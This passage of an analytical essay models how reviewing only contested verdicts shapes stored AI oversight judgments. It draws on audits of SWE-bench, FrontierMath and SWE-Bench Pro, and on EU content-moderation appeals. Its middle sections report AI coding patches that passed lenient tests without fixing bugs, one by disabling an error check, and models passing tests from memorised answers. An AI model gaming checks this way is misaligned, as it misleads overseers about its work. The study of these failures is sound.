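In the second system, reviewers are right more often than not, but their reviews still eliminate most of the good verdicts. In the first period, they wrongly overturn 96 good verdicts and correct only two or three bad ones, because they see so few bad ones. At these reopening rates, reviewers would have to be right about 94% of the time to keep even half of the verdicts good.

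In the second system, 60% of the reviewed verdicts are good after the first period, compared with 74% of those that nobody reopened. A developer who assumed that reviewed verdicts are more reliable and gave them extra weight in training would therefore make things worse.

Shared blind spots would also weaken the first system. If reviewers corrected only 20% of the bad verdicts they saw, and still wrongly overturned 20% of the good ones, the long-run share of good verdicts would fall from 92% to 75%.

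The formula leaves out new verdicts, which would weaken the effect. If the developer replaced a tenth of the stored verdicts each period with new ones, 80% of them good, the share of good verdicts in the second system would settle at about 41%, still only roughly half the share among the new ones.

### Choices that courts do not have

A court has to wait for someone to sue, but a developer can reopen any verdict it has stored. It could pick some at random, so that it reviewed pleasing errors as often as unpopular ones. The next table shows the long-run share of good verdicts if the developer reviews only randomly chosen verdicts, or if it reviews the contested verdicts plus a random 20% of all verdicts each period.

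| How verdicts are chosen for review | People notice and dislike errors | Errors please and good verdicts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contests only | 92% | 9% |
| Contests plus a random 20% | 86% | 42% |
| Random choice only | 80% | 60% |

Reopening verdicts at random loses some of the benefit of selection where contests work well, but it prevents much of the damage where they don't. A developer may not know which situation it is in, so using both random and contested reopening seems sensible. A random sample also helps estimate how common each kind of error is, which contested cases can't do. But random choice alone can't raise the share of good verdicts above the reviewers' accuracy, so it may be better to pay experts to review a small sample than to have ordinary raters review a large one. For example, a tax adviser would probably spot the mistake about the kitchen at once.

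A change of model could also trigger a review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes a test for when an update to a government agency's AI system amounts to changing the rule it applies, and therefore requires a new procedure. A developer could adopt a similar test and reopen the verdicts of a model it has replaced. Like random choice, this trigger doesn't depend on anyone complaining. It works best if the new model doesn't share the old one's weaknesses.

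Developers can also hide the first verdict from the reviewer, whereas an appeal judge has to read the decision she is reviewing. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which an earlier score for the same item pulled a model's judgment towards it. If reviewers uphold the first verdict half the time without thinking, the long-run share of good verdicts stays the same but takes about twice as long to reach, as with firm precedent in the two-rule model. Hiding the verdict matters more if reviewers defer mainly to approvals. In the second system, if this deference halved the number of bad verdicts they corrected and changed nothing else, the long-run share of good verdicts would fall from 9% to about 5%.

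Yao and colleagues also test a check of this kind, in which a model re-decides each stored case from its facts before another model sees it. They create the wrong verdicts by reversing correct ones at random. Real errors are probably harder to catch, because the facts that misled the first judge can also mislead the second. A developer also can't really hide a verdict from a model already trained on it.

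Limiting contests would reduce the advantage of having more money. In ordinary litigation, people can bring as many cases as they can pay for. A developer or regulator could instead give each party the same number of contests and forbid buying more. In the first period of the second system, the developer gets 240 good verdicts reopened and users get four bad ones reopened. With a limit of 20 contests each, the developer's contests would remove eight good verdicts instead of 96. Users would still correct only two or three bad ones, because they don't notice the rest. If a consumer group found 20 bad verdicts for users to contest, they would correct 12, more than the eight good verdicts removed, so the verdicts would improve overall.

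A company could get round such a limit by opening hundreds of accounts or running hundreds of agents, so the limit would have to apply to the person or organisation behind them. That means checking identities, which might discourage some of the users the limit is supposed to help.

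## What appeals and relabelling show

The reopening rates in the two long-run examples were hypothetical, but some real systems reopen contested judgments and publish counts. Developers recheck the answer keys of AI benchmarks, for instance, and social media users appeal when a platform removes their posts. But no one appears to have reopened only the contested judgments in a store of oversight judgments and followed the results over repeated rounds. Most published counts cover a single round, and few include a check of uncontested judgments.

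### Problems that models keep failing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes tests that the model can't see. The tests are in effect a stored judgment about which patches are acceptable, and developers have applied it to one model after another since 2024.

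OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

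In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover two other bugs as well.

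Auditing the problems that models keep failing is a good way to find tests that are too strict, because a test that rejects correct patches causes repeated failures. Models pass tests that accept incorrect patches, so nobody has a reason to look at them. This audit could therefore find many wrongful rejections but very few wrongful acceptances, however careful the engineers were. OpenAI reports no audit of the other 362 problems, so the 82 faulty problems found, 16% of the whole benchmark, are a minimum.

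Failure also becomes better evidence of a bad test as models improve. Suppose 80 of the 500 problems have tests that no reasonable patch can pass. A weak model that solves 20% of the other 420 will fail 416 problems, and only 19% of those have bad tests. A strong model that solves 90% of the same 420 will fail 122, and 66% of those have bad tests. An auditor who waits for strong models will waste much less time on sound problems.

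This stops working if models have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When a model passes a bad test from memory, the test no longer appears among the failures, so reviewers can miss even wrongful rejections.

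### Patches that passed

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked passing patches from three AI coding tools. The benchmark runs only some of each project's own tests, so they ran all of them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model try to write new tests on which the AI's patch and the original human fix behaved differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. In one, the program had been wrongly raising an error about imaginary coordinates, and the AI had simply switched off the check in the situation where the error appeared. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

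In a larger study, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure. They had language models write deliberately faulty patches that still passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Some of the new tests may be too strict. The method includes a step to loosen tests that reject correct alternatives, but it relies on three language models voting on which alternatives are correct.

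In the strictest check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review AI patches as if they were real submissions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so this rejection rate is not an error rate in the same sense as the other two.

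| Who checked | What they checked | Result | Error the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 59% had faulty tests | Wrongful rejection |
| Wang and colleagues | Passing patches from three tools | About 11% wrong (estimate) | Wrongful acceptance |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches | 20% failed stronger tests | Wrongful acceptance |
| METR | Passing patches on 95 problems | About half not good enough to merge | Wrongful acceptance |
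| METR | 31 failing patches on 27 problems | Valid patch rejected on 1 problem | Wrongful rejection |

The first and last rows can both be right because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a good patch, while METR's maintainers checked whether a particular rejected patch was good. An unfair test can still reject a patch that is wrong. METR's check also wasn't limited to problems that a model had repeatedly failed, and with 27 problems the true rate could easily be several times higher.

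OpenAI's audit alone would suggest that the benchmark was too harsh on models, but the checks of passing patches show that it was also too lenient, and possibly more so. A developer has a reason to investigate failures first, because a test that wrongly rejects patches lowers its model's score. But OpenAI also published the evidence that models had memorised answers, which inflates scores, including those of its own models.

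### Reviewers who reject good work

METR's study also contains a rare measure of how often a new review overturns a good judgment. The maintainers reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these patches when they did not know which ones were written by humans.

Not all of the other 32% were mistakes. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details. Still, if experts disagree with a third of their own projects' past decisions, reopening a judgment is riskier than it looks.

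Suppose reviewers reject 32% of the good verdicts they see but catch every bad one. If verdicts are reviewed at random, the share of good verdicts settles at 76%, so a store that was 90% good would get worse. If bad verdicts are three times as likely to be reviewed, the share settles at 90%. Selection helps most when reviewers often reject good verdicts, because it keeps most of those verdicts from being reviewed.

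OpenAI's audit dealt with the same risk by assigning several reviewers to each problem. That is expensive, and OpenAI could afford it partly because it reviewed only 138 problems.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, provides the closest thing to a comparison between random and targeted review, and the results do not favour random review.

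*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that expert mathematicians had checked every problem and that a second check of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were right and had people review them before changing anything. Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

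The most likely explanation for the gap is that the first reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who reads through the author's solution can easily make the same mistake. The set of problems also changed between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch may have counted more kinds of error the second time. Bad luck in the 2024 sample can't explain the gap, because even if the sample had contained only 20 problems, and 42% of all problems were faulty, the chance of finding one error or none would be about 3 in 10,000.

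This weakens one argument for reopening verdicts at random, that a random sample shows how common errors are, because reviewers can count only the errors they recognise. For FrontierMath, that figure was about an eighth of the later one, and it would have reassured anyone who relied on it.

The 2026 review seems to have covered the whole benchmark, and no outside complaint appears to have prompted it. But Epoch didn't explain in its notice what the flags were based on. If the AI reviewers solved each problem afresh and compared answers, the review didn't depend on earlier failures. If they looked at problems where strong models' answers kept differing from the stored one, the review worked much like OpenAI's audit.

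The difference matters less for this benchmark, because nearly all the errors probably ran in one direction. A model's answer has to match the stored answer exactly, and the chance of guessing it is below 1%. A wrong stored answer therefore rejects every correct solution but almost never accepts an incorrect one, unless the model makes the same mistake as the author. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, as expected, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar.

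By contrast, the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote changed the systems' ranking. Wrongful rejections in FrontierMath seem to have lowered all models' scores about equally, while lenient programming tests raised some systems' scores more than others. If that is typical, a developer who uses such scores to choose between models, or to train them, should worry more about wrongful acceptances, which reviewing only failures misses.

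### Models as reviewers

After its 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI and human reviewers on the same problems.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public problems and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken problems, and the engineers found 249.

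The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete patches pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 problems, compared with about 30 in the agent review. The engineers aren't necessarily right, but the result fits a worry that models reviewing other models' verdicts may be better at spotting unfair rejections than undeserved approvals.

A language model will probably find more errors if it is asked to attack a verdict than if it is asked whether the verdict seems sound, because attacking a verdict requires looking for errors even when everyone is content with it. In Yu and colleagues' study, language models found a great many lenient tests because their task was to write a wrong patch that would pass.

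Neither audit reports how many faults its first step missed. The 445 problems the filter did not flag got no deeper review, so nobody knows how many are broken. The audits also examined human-written tests, not a model's verdicts. An experiment on challenged AI verdicts would have to report how often challenges correct wrong verdicts and how often they overturn right ones. None of these studies reports both rates.

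The history of the two benchmarks is perhaps the closest thing to repeated review. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. In 2024, experts working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of its problems, three experts to each, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, a stronger model's failures exposed at least 82 more faults among those 500. The later round found errors that the earlier one had missed, which broadly fits Rubin and Priest's argument.

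But the replacement was no better. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, compared with at least 16% of the benchmark it replaced, and has stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro. (The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the filter covered every problem in SWE-Bench Pro and the earlier audit covered only failures.) In the two-rule model, rejecting the bad rule automatically brings in the good one, but OpenAI could show that the old benchmark was faulty without having a sound one to replace it.

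### Appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms reopen far more judgments than researchers do when they relabel any benchmark. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave a reported post up. They can appeal to the platform or take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million content moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and about 30% of those appeals succeeded (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

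The 30% is the share of appeals upheld. It is not the share of decisions appealed, which would require the total number of decisions, and it is not the share of decisions that were wrong. Nor can it show whether people contest bad decisions more often than good ones. Suppose the people who hear appeals are always right. Let r be the share of appeals that succeed, e the share of all decisions that are wrong, and m and n the rates at which users appeal wrong and right decisions. Then

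r / (1 − r) = (e / (1 − e)) × (m / n)

With r at 30%, the left side is about 0.43. The table gives the implied m / n, the ratio the selection argument depends on.

| Share of all decisions that are wrong | How often users appeal wrong decisions, relative to right ones |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 times as often |
| 10% | 3.9 times as often |
| 30% | Equally often |
| 50% | 0.4 times as often |

The reversal rate would be the same if 5% of decisions were wrong and users were very good at choosing which to appeal, or if half were wrong and users mostly accepted bad decisions and appealed good ones. A random sample that included unappealed decisions would help distinguish these cases, but the Commission's totals include no such sample.

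Platforms also judge their own appeals, so some of the roughly 115 million decisions they upheld may have been wrong. The out-of-court bodies review decisions from outside the platforms, but they see only a tiny and unusual selection of cases. Of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin has the most detailed figures. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) covers its first ten months, from November 2024 to August 2025. It received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope, and made over 1,500 decisions. More than three-quarters went against the platform. That sounds damning, but as Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* points out, an incorrect decision was only one of the reasons for overturning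 a platform. (The Centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its own moderation.)

A better measure counts only disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe could review the content. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received 24,000 disputes, more than 12,000 of them in scope, and decided more than 10,000. It could review the content in nearly 3,000, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. Pingen gives a similar rate, 52%, for more than 1,800 cases before out-of-court bodies.

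In the other 7,000 or so decisions, the Centre ruled without seeing the disputed content. It says platforms are unable or unwilling to supply it in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. An outside reviewer of AI verdicts would also depend on the developer's records, and a right to reopen a verdict is of little use if the developer doesn't hand over the exchange that led to it.

Unlike the audit of SWE-bench Verified, these disputes cover errors in both directions. Someone who reports a post that stays up can challenge that decision. The Centre disagreed with platforms more often about content left up (63%) than about content removed (52%), so wrongful acceptances come to light when somebody who dislikes the result has the right to complain. But these percentages can't show which kind of error platforms make more often, because people choose which decisions to challenge.

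### Who appeals

These figures include almost nothing about the people who appeal. They don't show whether users with a business to protect appeal more often than casual users, or whether a few people bring many of the disputes, so they can't be used to test the objection that repeat players get most of the reviews.

The number of appeals depends heavily on something other than the number of errors. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to RTÉ, and platforms surely did not start making nine times as many errors in those eleven months. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, written from inside the Centre, says that most people in the EU had no idea such bodies existed in 2024. The Centre received 23 cases on its first day in Dublin. More people know about it now, and greater awareness could bring in a larger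 share of the bad decisions or just more appeals of every kind.

A body's rules on which disputes it will hear also affect the selection of cases. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over removed posts and suspended accounts only from the past six months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It therefore won't review a wrongful suspension if the user waits longer than that, whereas a farmer can challenge a rule that is a century old. Hungary's body works only in Hungarian and charges a small fee, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which also warns that the bodies started at different times and report on different periods. A difference between two bodies' reversal rates may therefore reflect who could use them and when, rather than how well the platforms decided.
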